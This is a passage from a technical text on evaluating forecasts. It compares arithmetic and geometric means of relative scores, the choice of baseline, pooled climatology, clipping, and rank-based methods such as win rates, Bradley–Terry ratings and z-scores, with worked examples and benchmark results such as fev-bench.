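Genov and colleagues offer the median alongside the two means on their benchmark's website, but the median lacks the third property. The medians of (1, 2, 4) and (8, 1, 1) are 2 and 1, whose product is 2, but the median of the products, (8, 2, 4), is 4. A ranking by median relative score can therefore change with the baseline. Fleming and Wallace's theorem covers only averages, and counting the series on which each model has the lower loss also gives a result that does not depend on the baseline.

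Subtracting the geometric mean from 1 gives the combined skill score. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) does this for a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. In the building example, the combined skill scores are 0.434 for P and 0.463 for Q. Averaging the skill scores of the separate series instead would bring back the arithmetic mean, because the average of $1-r_i$ is $1-A$. Taking a geometric mean of the skill scores would not work either, because some of them may be negative.

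Compared with the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean reduces the effect of large ratios but increases the effect of small ones. Suppose a model matches the baseline on nine series. If its relative score on a tenth series is 10, the arithmetic mean is 1.9 and the geometric mean is 1.26. If the tenth score is 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.91 and the geometric mean is 0.79. A single score of zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. *This Time is Different* (2025) handles zeros with a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to every value before averaging, and Shchur and colleagues limit ratios to a fixed range. With either change, the geometric mean loses the third property, so the ranking may again depend on the baseline.

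### Expert adjustments to sales forecasts

Davydenko and Fildes proposed the average relative MAE, or AvgRelMAE, for comparing forecasts across many products. It is a geometric mean in which each series has a weight equal to its number of forecasts:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}=\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i\ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ compares the MAE of two forecasts for the same periods, unlike in the MASE. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, give analysts the option of guarding against outliers by leaving out the 5% of series with the highest values of $n_i\ln r_i$ and the 5% with the lowest. They report that any percentage between 2% and 10% works reasonably well.

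They applied the measure to the 412 household and personal care products mentioned earlier. Between March 2004 and July 2007 the company's staff changed 4,779 of 6,882 statistical forecasts by hand. For the changed forecasts, with the original statistical forecasts as the baseline, the results were:

| Measure | Statistical forecast | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | 47.9% | 56.9% |
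| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Measured by the MAPE, the staff's changes made the forecasts considerably worse, but measured by the AvgRelMAE, they reduced the error by 10% on average, or by 11% without the extreme series. Downward adjustments reduced the error by 29%, far more than the upward ones described earlier. Overall, 57% of the staff's changes brought the forecast closer to actual demand.

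This study is good evidence against percentage errors but weaker evidence against the arithmetic mean. The MASE, which is an arithmetic mean of ratios, also improved, from 0.96 to 0.90. Davydenko and Fildes distrust the MASE because some short series have small denominators. The logarithms of the relative MAEs were distributed more symmetrically, which makes their average more stable.

### When total cost matters

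Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". In Smith's view the ultimate measure of a computer is the time it needs for a given amount of work. Smith took an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, in which three processors run two programs that make up 60% and 40% of the workload:

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
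|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 (weight 0.6) | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time for program 2 (weight 0.4) | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the slowest on this workload but has the lowest geometric mean. Compared with X, it takes half as long on program 1 and twice as long on program 2. The geometric mean gives more weight to the halving because program 1 has the larger share of the work, but the halving saves only 10 units of time, while the doubling adds 40. Dividing all the times by those of a reference processor does not help, since the geometric mean ranks the processors in the same order whatever the reference.

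In another of Smith's examples, one computer runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and a second computer runs them in 10 and 100 seconds. The geometric means of their times are equal, although the first computer takes 1,001 seconds in total and the second takes 110.

Smith recommends adding up the times first and then dividing by the reference machine's total, which gives the ratio of totals. Smith says that Fleming and Wallace themselves used the processor example to show that a weighted sum is appropriate for raw times. Smith disagrees with them about whether to divide each program's time by a reference before averaging.

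Smith is right when the total is meaningful and the workload is known. Running times can be added because a computer that runs programs one after another is busy for the sum of their times. Kilowatt-hours and cubic metres can be added only after they are converted to money. At the prices used earlier, errors cost the building's owner 290 euros a month with the naive forecast, 132 with P and 144 with Q, so the relative costs are 0.46 for P and 0.50 for Q. The geometric mean ranks Q first whatever the baseline, which is wrong for this owner because P costs less.

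The designers of a public benchmark usually don't know what an error costs in each series, since the series may come from power markets, hospitals and shops. Any total loss would therefore depend on the units or on invented prices. The geometric mean depends on neither, and at least measures the factor by which the model's loss typically differs from the baseline's. Readers who know their costs can calculate their own total instead if the benchmark publishes the loss on each series.

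### Dividing by forecast, by series or by task

The analyst must also decide how many losses to combine before dividing. One option is to divide each error by the baseline's error for the same period. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is the mean relative absolute error (MRAE), and their geometric mean is the geometric mean relative absolute error (GMRAE).

The MRAE and GMRAE can both be misleading when the baseline is almost exactly right by luck. Suppose the baseline misses by 1 on a calm day and by 99 on a stormy day, while the model misses by 10 and 50 on the same days. The model's total error is 40% lower, but its daily error ratios are 10 and 0.51. These give an MRAE of 5.3 and a GMRAE of 2.2, which both make the model look much worse than the baseline.

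The GMRAE also cannot handle errors of exactly zero, which are common for products that sell only occasionally. Near-perfect forecasts can lower it a lot, even when the same method sometimes makes very large errors. Davydenko and Fildes simulated a method whose errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, so that most are small but a few are very large, and compared it with one whose errors are normally distributed with a variance of 2.5. The first method's root mean squared error is 10% higher, but its GMRAE relative to the second is 0.76, an apparent improvement of 24%. Its MAE is about 13% lower, so the GMRAE also exaggerates its advantage in absolute error.

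Averaging the errors within each series before dividing largely avoids these problems, as long as each series has enough forecasts. With only one forecast per series, the AvgRelMAE equals the GMRAE. Davydenko and Fildes found that the distortion is negligible with more than about five forecasts per series.

Many benchmarks divide the model's score by the baseline's only once per task, and a task can contain thousands of series. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model, describes this method in GIFT-Eval, a standard benchmark with 97 tasks. For each of nine quantiles, GIFT-Eval adds up the quantile losses over all series and periods in a task and divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes. It averages the nine results, divides by the seasonal naive forecast's value for the same task, and takes the geometric mean over the tasks. The sum of the absolute outcomes is the same for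 the model and the baseline, so it cancels, leaving a ratio of total losses within each task. Large series dominate these totals.

If the building's electricity and water use formed one such task, the better model would again depend on the units. The series in a real dataset usually share a unit, so the main problem is that they differ in size. If errors are proportional to sales, a product that sells 10,000 items a month counts as much as 100 products that sell 100 items each. A geometric mean over tasks does not change this, because the large series already dominate each task's score.

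Shchur and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling each series before combining the series in a task. They divide each series' quantile loss by the average absolute change from one season to the next in its past data, as in the MASE. The M4 and M5 forecasting competitions used equivalent measures. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) also starts from the MASE. It divides the model's MASE on each dataset by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over datasets.

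Scaling removes the units and size of each series, but it brings back the arithmetic mean inside each task. Suppose the building's past electricity use changed by 1,000 kWh from one month to the next, and its water use by 10 m³. The average scaled error is then 0.60 for P and 0.54 for Q. If the manager instead scales by the change from one year to the next, and those changes were 500 kWh and 20 m³, the averages are 0.60 for P and 0.63 for Q. The seasonal period used for scaling can therefore reverse the order of two models within a task. Shchur and colleagues' claim that their ranking does not depend on the baseline applies to the baseline that divides the task's loss, not to the scaling of the series inside the task.

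Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the level at which scores are divided affects rankings. They tested 12 models on TIME, a benchmark with 98 tasks from 50 datasets. For the overall ranking, they divided once per task. For a second analysis, they divided separately for each sequence and grouped the sequences by properties such as trend strength. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 remained the best two models in most groups, but the order of the next three varied. The researchers consider the right level an open question.

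The two analyses also weight the data differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the level. A dataset of records from cloud computers has 989 series of three variables each, or nearly 3,000 sequences, but only one task. A dataset of Finnish road traffic has one sequence but three tasks, because the benchmark uses three horizons for it. The road traffic therefore has three times the weight of the cloud records in an average over tasks, but far less weight in an average over sequences.

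### Weights between series

The effect of equal weights depends on which series the benchmark contains. The European power benchmark of Genov and colleagues has 22 equally weighted series: six each for prices, wind and solar, and four for load. They left out the two Danish load series because equal weights would have given too much influence to their few days of data.

Climatology, one of the simple forecasts in this benchmark, uses data from the same time of day and time of year in earlier years. Its relative MAE is 1.17 for prices, 0.63 for wind, 0.87 for solar and 1.84 for load. Its geometric mean over the 22 series is 0.99, slightly better than the baseline. Giving prices, wind, solar and load equal weight would raise the geometric mean to 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline. An arithmetic mean over the 22 series would be at least 1.06.

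An overall average can also hide opposite results for different kinds of series. *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (Di Fonzo and Girolimetto, 2021) evaluates forecasts of 525 monthly series on Australian tourism. There are 304 detailed series, each covering a single region and purpose of travel, and 221 totals, such as all visits to one state. One of the methods adjusts the detailed forecasts so that they add up to the forecast for the whole country. One month ahead, this method improved accuracy on the totals, with a geometric mean relative MSE of 0.977, but reduced it on the detailed series, where the figure was 1.023. The overall figure was 1.003 because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

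Di Fonzo and Girolimetto could have used the root mean squared error instead of the mean squared error without changing the order of the methods. The geometric mean of the squared ratios is the square of the geometric mean of the ratios, so the two measures always give the same ranking. With an arithmetic mean, the rankings can differ.

The AvgRelMAE gives more weight to series with more forecasts. Suppose the building manager had 24 months of electricity forecasts and 12 months of water forecasts, with the same MAEs as before. Against the naive forecast, P's AvgRelMAE would be (0.4² × 0.8)^(1/3) = 0.504 and Q's would be (0.48² × 0.6)^(1/3) = 0.517. P would be ahead, as it is whenever electricity has more than about 61% of the weight in the geometric mean. Having more forecasts for a series provides more evidence about it, but doesn't necessarily make its errors more important. Davydenko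 and Fildes note that a company may prefer to weight its products by profitability.

Any fixed weights keep the ranking independent of the baseline, because a weighted geometric mean still has the first and third of Fleming and Wallace's properties. But weights do not act as prices, since doubling a series' weight squares its ratio in the product, while doubling its price doubles the cost of its errors. In Smith's example, the slowest processor had the best geometric mean even though the weights matched the workload exactly.

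## Which baseline should be used, and how much does it matter?

When an analyst combines relative scores with a geometric mean, the choice of baseline does not affect the order of the models, as shown earlier. But it does affect the size of every score and which models count as having skill.

### Same ranking, different scores

Suppose the building manager already receives forecasts from the utility company, with an MAE of 420 kWh for electricity and 7 m³ for water. The manager could use these as the baseline, or use the better simple forecast for each series, which is the seasonal naive forecast for electricity and the naive forecast for water. Mixing baselines this way does not affect the ranking, because every model's error on a given series is still divided by the same baseline error.

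| Baseline | MAE, electricity (kWh) | MAE, water (m³) | Geometric mean score, model P | Geometric mean score, model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1,000 | 10 | 0.566 | 0.537 |
| Seasonal naive | 500 | 20 | 0.566 | 0.537 |
| Better simple forecast for each series | 500 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.759 |
| Utility's forecast | 420 | 7 | 1.043 | 0.990 |

P's score is 5.4% higher than Q's in every row, but P's skill is 43% against the naive forecast, 20% against the better simple forecasts and −4% against the utility's forecast. The 43% is high partly because the naive forecast is poor for electricity. The gap between P's and Q's skill scores also grows, from 3 percentage points in the first row to 5 in the last.

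A reader can switch to a new baseline by dividing each model's score by the new baseline's score. In the fev-bench results of Shchur and colleagues, the model Chronos-2 has a skill of 47% against the seasonal naive forecast, 64% against the naive forecast and 34% against an ensemble of statistical models. AutoTheta, an automated classical method, is 35% better than the naive forecast, 5.5% better than the seasonal naive forecast and 19% worse than the ensemble. These conversions are exact only if the benchmark did not limit any extreme ratios, a step explained below.

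The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. *Mind the Baseline* (2025) compares ten baselines on data from forecast hubs, which collect predictions of the same epidemic from many research teams. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline. Some baselines also changed the order of the models considerably. Using a geometric mean over the same cases for every model would have prevented this, but the baseline can affect the ranking when the mean is arithmetic or forecasts are missing.

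A count of models that beat the baseline is therefore hard to interpret by itself. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22. That could mean that the models were poor or that the baseline was hard to beat.

### How a weak baseline creates apparent skill

Nobody can expect to beat the naive forecast on a random walk, and Hewamalage and colleagues add that a large enough dataset should show that any apparent gain is due to chance. But on pure noise (independent values around a fixed average), a forecaster who gives that average every month has a skill of 50% over the naive forecast in squared error, without knowing anything else about the next value. If the values are normally distributed, the skill in MAE is 29%.

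Spare parts are a more extreme case. Suppose a part never sells in two consecutive months. The naive forecast is wrong in the month of each sale and again in the month after. A forecast of zero every month is wrong only once per sale, so it has half the naive forecast's MAE and a skill of 50%, even though a company that relied on it would never stock the part.

Most series lie between pure noise and a random walk. Suppose that a series tends to return to its average $\mu$:

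$$y_{t+1}-\mu=\rho\,(y_t-\mu)+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one value and the next, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is an unpredictable change. If the series has variance $v$, the expected squared errors are $v$ for a forecast of the average, $2v(1-\rho)$ for the naive forecast, and $v(1-\rho^2)$ for the best possible forecast, $\mu+\rho(y_t-\mu)$. The best forecast's skill is therefore $(1-\rho)/2$ against the naive forecast and $\rho^2$ against the average:

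| Correlation $\rho$ | Best possible skill against the naive forecast | Best possible skill against the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 98% |

The naive forecast is the stronger baseline when the correlation is above 0.5, and the average is stronger when it is below. With a correlation of 0.9, the best possible model has 5% skill against the naive forecast and 81% skill against the average.

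Which baseline is stronger also depends on the horizon, because the correlation between values $h$ periods apart is $\rho^h$. With $\rho=0.9$, the best possible skill against the naive forecast rises from 5% one month ahead to 36% twelve months ahead, while skill against the average falls from 81% to 8%. Skill against the naive forecast rises because the naive forecast gets worse faster than the best one, not because the forecaster does better at long range.

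Meteorologists call the naive forecast persistence. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, uses simplified scenarios to show that persistence is harder to beat than a random forecast. This also follows from the formulas above, since a random draw from the past values of the series has an expected squared error of $2v$. The naive forecast has the same expected error at $\rho=0$ and a smaller one at any positive correlation.

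Benchmark designers can remove some of the series on which the baseline is too easy to beat. Qiao and colleagues used a statistical test to flag series that looked like pure noise, and human reviewers then decided what to exclude. Even after this screening, most of the 12 models they tested had larger gains over the seasonal naive forecast on series whose average or variability shifts over time, which made up about 17% of the total. They attribute this partly to the baseline, which adapts poorly to such shifts. If sales grow by 10% a year, for example, a forecast that repeats last year's value is always about 9% too low. High relative skill on these series therefore doesn't mean that they are easy to forecast or that the models' errors are small.

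### Pooled averages

A long-run average can also be too weak a baseline if it combines places or seasons that differ. The problem is easiest to see with forecasts of yes-or-no events, such as whether it will rain. The usual loss for these forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).

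*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes a hypothetical planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather from day to day, so the best available forecast is each island's long-run distribution of temperatures. The event being forecast is a temperature above zero. Temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other. If $\alpha$ is about 1.28, the event happens on 90% of days on the first island and 10% on the second.

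Forecasting each island's own rate has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Pooling the data from both islands gives an average rate of 50%, and forecasting 50% everywhere has a Brier score of 0.25. Against this baseline, the local rates have a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 64%, even though they contain no information about a particular day. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island and found that the reported skill rose from zero as the difference between the two climates grew.

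The size of this effect follows from an identity. With $K$ places that contribute equally many cases, event rates $p_k$ and an average rate $\bar p$,

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(1-p_k)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the pooled baseline's expected loss. The first term on the right is the loss from forecasting the local rates, and the second is the variance of those rates across places. In the example, 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, and the apparent skill is 0.16/0.25.

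Pooling also makes real differences between models look smaller. Suppose a model on a less chaotic planet can predict some of the daily weather and has a Brier score of 0.06. Its skill is 33% against the local rates and 76% against the pooled rate. Its lead over a forecaster who knows only the local rates is 33 percentage points with the local baseline but only 12 with the pooled one.

The same thing can happen whenever groups differ in their usual level. If some patients are generally happier than others, for instance, forecasting each patient's own average mood looks skilful against the average of all patients. Seasons and times of day can have this effect too. Hydrologists often use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a skill score whose baseline is the mean observed river flow. *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics* (Coderre, Knoben and colleagues,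 2026) reports that this baseline produces strong spatial patterns in the scores. If a regular yearly cycle accounts for 80% of the variance of a river's flow, forecasting the usual flow for each date gives an efficiency of 0.8 without any knowledge of this year's weather.

Hamill and Juras found a similar distortion in real forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day in the contiguous United States. They used the equitable threat score, which rewards correct predictions of an event beyond the number expected by chance. The score was about 0.42 when they pooled all locations over 25 winters, but about 0.28 when they divided the locations into six groups by how often heavy rain occurred and averaged the groups' scores.

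There are three ways to correct a pooled Brier skill score:

- The analyst can calculate the baseline's loss from local rates, and then divide the total losses as before. This removes the false skill, but places where the outcome is more uncertain still count for more. With event rates of 10% and 50%, the baseline losses are 0.09 and 0.25, so the second place has 74% of the weight.
- The analyst can calculate a separate skill score for each place and average them. Each place then has a weight proportional to its number of cases, but scores from small samples can be erratic.
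- The analyst can redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. But this may no longer be the event that users care about, since frost damages crops at the same temperature everywhere.

Local averages need enough data, preferably from outside the test period. If an analyst estimates an event rate from the same 10 days used for testing, the baseline already reflects the test outcomes, so its expected loss is 10% too low. A forecaster who knew the true rate would then appear to have a skill of about −11%. Hamill and Juras recommend checking that a climatological forecast scores zero before using any skill score.

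### What each baseline tests

CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research centre, says that the baseline is generally an unskilled forecast such as chance, persistence or climatology. But a user who already has a good forecast needs a more demanding comparison. The main choices are:

| Baseline | Forecast | What a better score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The last value | The model predicts some of the change from the current level |
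| Seasonal naive | The value one season earlier | The model improves on repeating last season's pattern |
| Climatology | The long-run average or distribution for that place and time of year | The model has information about this particular period |
| Operational forecast | The forecast already in use | Switching to the model would have improved accuracy |
| Strong statistical model | An established method fitted to the data | The model improves on good existing methods |

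The first three baselines take little compute and are easy to reproduce. The live benchmark TS-Arena's *Statistical Baselines* page treats the naive and seasonal naive forecasts as a minimum standard, and says that a large pretrained model that does worse than the seasonal naive forecast probably has a wrong setting or faulty data. Beating these forecasts does not show that a complex model is worth its cost.

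Climatology suits long horizons, where the latest value helps little in predicting the future. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* describes the 30-year average as a common standard for its seasonal outlooks. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* reports that historical distributions have also been competitive for forecasting West Nile virus.

A baseline for probabilistic forecasts must also express uncertainty. The US COVID-19 hub's baseline used the latest week's deaths as its median and based the spread on past weekly changes, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. The West Nile study used a similar baseline that includes each past change both as it occurred and with its sign reversed, so rises and falls are equally likely.

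A baseline with a reasonable median can still be weak if its spread is wrong. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* uses a naive baseline with the same spread at every horizon. If case numbers followed a random walk, the typical error four weeks ahead would be twice the error one week ahead, so intervals of the right width for one week would be half as wide as they should be at four. *Mind the Baseline* found that even baselines with well-calibrated intervals did not necessarily forecast well.

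The German and Polish study began with only the naive baseline. The researchers later added two others, an extrapolation of the latest growth rate and a standard exponential smoothing model, because they wanted comparisons that were simple but not completely naive. The naive forecast is easy to beat during rapid growth. If weekly cases rise from 100 to 200 and then to 400, it is 200 too low for the third week, while extrapolation is right. But if cases stay at 200 in the third week, the naive forecast is right and extrapolation is 200 too high. A model's apparent skill can therefore depend on which phases of the epidemic the test covers.

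When the decision is whether to replace or change an operational forecast, that forecast is the natural baseline. Davydenko and Fildes, for example, compared the company's adjusted sales forecasts with its original statistical forecasts. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (2026) similarly uses a replica of the European COVID-19 hub's own ensemble as the baseline, rather than the hub's published naive baseline, because the study was about how to build better combined forecasts. The original ensemble would have been an inconsistent baseline because the hub had switched from averaging the models to taking their median, so the replica used the median throughout.

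*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a 2020 set of guidelines, recommends that researchers justify their choice of comparison. If a published model is already significantly better than simple ones, the guidelines recommend comparing with that model as far as possible. But a strong baseline's results can depend on software settings, and it may not finish running. In fev-bench, the ensemble of statistical models exceeded the six-hour limit on four of the 100 tasks.

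*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* acknowledges that the right baseline for epidemics is not obvious. If a benchmark uses geometric means and publishes the scores of several simple and strong forecasts, it doesn't need to settle on one baseline, because readers can convert the results to whichever one fits their question.

### Baseline losses near zero

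A baseline can also be too good on a few series. If the naive forecast has an MAE of 0.01 on a series that barely moved and a model has an MAE of 1, the model's relative score is 100. That counts as a very bad result, even though the model's error may be trivial in practice.

The geometric mean reduces the effect of such ratios but does not remove it. Suppose a model matches the baseline on 99 of 100 tasks and has a relative score of 0.01 on the other. Its geometric mean is

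$$\left(1^{99}\times 0.01\right)^{1/100}=0.955$$

This is a skill of 4.5%, the same as if the model had reduced the loss by 4.5% on every task. With 20 tasks, the same single result would give a skill of 21%. A ratio of 100 on one task would instead raise the geometric mean over 100 tasks to 1.047.

Exact zeros are worse, because a single ratio of zero makes the model look perfect overall, and a baseline loss of zero leaves no usable ratio. Leaving out every series on which the baseline is perfect is not neutral, because it removes exactly those series on which no model could have beaten the baseline. Leaving out a model's perfect forecasts is not neutral either. In the sales data of Davydenko and Fildes, a geometric mean of single-month error ratios would have to omit the 61 of 4,779 adjusted forecasts that were exactly right.

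Screening the data avoids some of these cases. Qiao and colleagues flagged series in which the five most common values made up most of the observations. But many products that sell only occasionally would also be flagged, because most of their values are zero. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether such a series is a faulty record or a real forecasting problem.

Davydenko and Fildes offer the option of trimming, which leaves out the series with the most extreme ratios. Trimming works well when a few ratios are unreliable. But it may remove different series for different models, so their scores may no longer cover the same data. The baseline also helps determine which ratios are extreme, so changing it can change the ranking. Trimming as much as possible leaves only the median ratio, and a ranking by medians can also depend on the baseline.

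Clipping keeps every task but limits the size of its ratio. Shchur and colleagues replace ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 100 with 100. No single task can then change the result by more than a known amount, and a ratio of zero no longer makes the whole score perfect. However, they note that the ranking is independent of the baseline only if every ratio stays within the limits. An example with two tasks shows why. Model V has losses of 1 and 20, and model W has losses of 10 and 5:

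| Baseline losses | Clipping | Geometric mean score, model V | Geometric mean score, model W | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | No effect | 0.316 | 0.500 | V |
| 2,000 and 10 | Not applied | 0.032 | 0.050 | V |
| 2,000 and 10 | Applied | 0.141 | 0.071 | W |

With the weaker baseline, the ratios on the first task are 0.0005 for V and 0.005 for W. Clipping raises both to 0.01, which removes V's tenfold advantage on that task but leaves W's fourfold advantage on the second. People running a benchmark can rule out such reversals by checking that no ratio reached a limit. If any did, they can repeat the calculation with wider limits to see whether the ranking changes.

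## How do relative scores compare with ranks and win rates?

Ranks and win rates also remove the units of the data, because they depend only on which model had the lower loss on each series. They need no baseline, and a few extreme results cannot dominate them. But they don't measure how much better one model is than another, and the order of two models can change when a third is added to the comparison.

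### Average ranks and win rates

To calculate average ranks, an analyst orders the models on each series, gives rank 1 to the lowest loss, and averages each model's ranks over all series. The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models in which a model has the lower loss. With $m$ series or tasks, $N$ models, and a loss of $L_{ij}$ for model $j$ on task $i$, the win rate of model $j$ is

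$$W_j=\frac{1}{m(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\mathbf{1}\{L_{ij}<L_{ik}\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{L_{ij}=L_{ik}\}\right)$$

A tie therefore counts as half a win. In the building manager's example, the results are:

| Forecast | Rank, electricity | Rank, water | Average rank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 83% |
| Model Q | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 83% |
| Naive | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 17% |
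| Seasonal naive | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 17% |

P and Q tie on win rate because each wins once. The geometric mean puts Q ahead because Q's loss is 25% lower than P's on water, while P's loss is only 17% lower than Q's on electricity.

Average rank and win rate always put the models in the same order. A model's rank on a task is 1, plus the number of models with a lower loss, plus half the number of ties. Its wins on that task, with ties counted as halves, therefore equal $N$ minus its rank. Dividing by the $N-1$ opponents and averaging over tasks gives

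$$W_j=\frac{N-\text{average rank}_j}{N-1}$$

For P, this is (4 − 1.5)/3 = 0.83. Shchur and colleagues, who give this proof, prefer win rates because they always lie between 0 and 1, while the range of average ranks grows with the number of models.

Ranks and win rates still work where ratios fail, such as when the baseline loss is zero or when the loss is the logarithmic score, whose ratios depend on the units. They are also the same whether the analyst compares models on each task by mean squared error or by its square root.

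### Bradley–Terry ratings

The Bradley–Terry model turns wins and losses into a rating for each competitor. Chess players know a version of it as the Elo rating. If $\theta_j$ is the rating of model $j$, the probability that it beats model $k$ on a task is

$$\Pr(j\text{ beats }k)=\sigma(\theta_j-\theta_k),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The Elo scale multiplies these ratings by a constant, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Analysts choose the ratings that make the observed wins most likely. At those ratings, every model's predicted wins match its actual wins:

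$$\sum_{k\neq j}W_{jk}=\sum_{k\neq j}\sigma(\theta_j-\theta_k)$$

Here $W_{jk}$ is the share of tasks on which $j$ beats $k$. Shchur and colleagues use this condition to prove that ratings and win rates put the models in the same order when every model has forecast every task. If $j$ has a higher rating than $k$, it has a better chance than $k$ of beating each other model, and a better than even chance of beating $k$. Its predicted wins are therefore higher than $k$'s and, by the condition, its actual wins are too.

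Win rates and ratings can order models differently if the models have faced different opponents. Suppose model X has faced only a strong model and beaten it on 60% of tasks, while model Y has faced only the naive forecast and beaten it on 70%. Y has the higher win rate. But if the strong model beats the naive forecast on 90% of tasks, the odds that X would beat the naive forecast are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93%, so X has the higher rating.

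Sometimes no finite set of ratings fits best. In the building example, P and Q beat both baselines on both series, so widening the gap between their ratings and the baselines' ratings always improves the fit.

### Other models can change the order

P and Q tie on average rank, but a third model can break the tie in either direction:

| Extra model's MAEs | Average rank, P | Average rank, Q | Better model |
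|---|---|---|---|
| No extra model | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| 440 kWh and 9 m³ | 1.5 | 2 | P |
| 490 kWh and 7 m³ | 2 | 1.5 | Q |

Both extra models have a higher geometric mean loss than P and Q. The first falls between P and Q on electricity, which moves Q to third, and the second falls between them on water, which moves P to third. A slightly worse copy of P, with MAEs of 405 kWh and 8.1 m³, would also put P ahead of Q. A developer can therefore improve the leaderboard position of their best model by submitting several versions of it. With geometric means, P's score stays 5.4% higher than Q's whichever other models are included.

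Removing one model from a large field usually has little effect. When Shchur and colleagues left the model Moirai-2.0 out of their benchmark, fev-bench, the win rate of CatBoost, a machine-learning method, rose from 34.4% to 35.7%, and the leading model's fell by 0.1 percentage points. The skill scores did not change.

An analyst can avoid this dependence by reporting the win rate for each pair of models separately, but those results may not produce a ranking. Suppose three models have losses of 1, 2 and 3 on one task, 3, 1 and 2 on another, and 2, 3 and 1 on a third. The first model beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each on two of the three tasks. Geometric means cannot form such a cycle, because each model has a single geometric mean loss, whichever model it is compared with. In this example, all three means are equal.

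### Standardised scores

Standardised scores, or z-scores, keep some information about the size of differences. For each dataset, the analyst subtracts a model's loss from the average loss of all models and divides by the standard deviation of the models' losses, $s_i$:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{\bar L_i-L_{ij}}{s_i}$$

Higher z-scores are better, and the final score is their average over datasets. Changing the units multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the z-score stays the same. Adding a constant to every model's loss doesn't change it either, so z-scores can also combine logarithmic scores.

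However, the standard deviation depends on which models take part. In the building example, the average z-scores are:

| Forecasts in the comparison | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and both baselines | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| P, Q and the seasonal naive forecast | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| P, Q and the naive forecast | 0.43 | 0.89 |

Adding a bad model can make a series count for less because it increases the standard deviation. For example, the naive forecast is very poor on electricity. Removing it lowers the standard deviation for electricity from 237 to 43 kWh, so P's lead of 80 kWh grows from 0.34 to 1.85 standard deviations.

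*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares models on 101 datasets using both average ranks and z-scores. The models predict a number from the other entries in its row of a table, rather than from a time series. The two methods gave very similar rankings, with an average correlation of about 0.97 across losses. Models with similar results can still swap places between the two rankings. On the CRPS, for example, the two leading models had average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73.

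### Results from fev-bench

The benchmark fev-bench reports win rates and skill scores side by side, so readers can see how often the two measures order models differently. Its 100 tasks come from 96 datasets in seven fields, and about two thirds of the datasets are from energy, retail and cloud computing. In 46 tasks, the models also receive covariates, other data that may help with the forecast, such as prices, promotions or the weather.

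The main loss is the scaled quantile loss described earlier, for nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. For point forecasts, the benchmark uses the MASE. Shchur and colleagues tested 21 models, including these:

| Model | Win rate, quantile loss | Skill, quantile loss | Win rate, MASE | Skill, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% | 87.2% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% | 77.0% | 30.0% |
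| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% | 70.5% | 27.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% | 63.9% | 29.8% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% | 47.7% | 16.4% |
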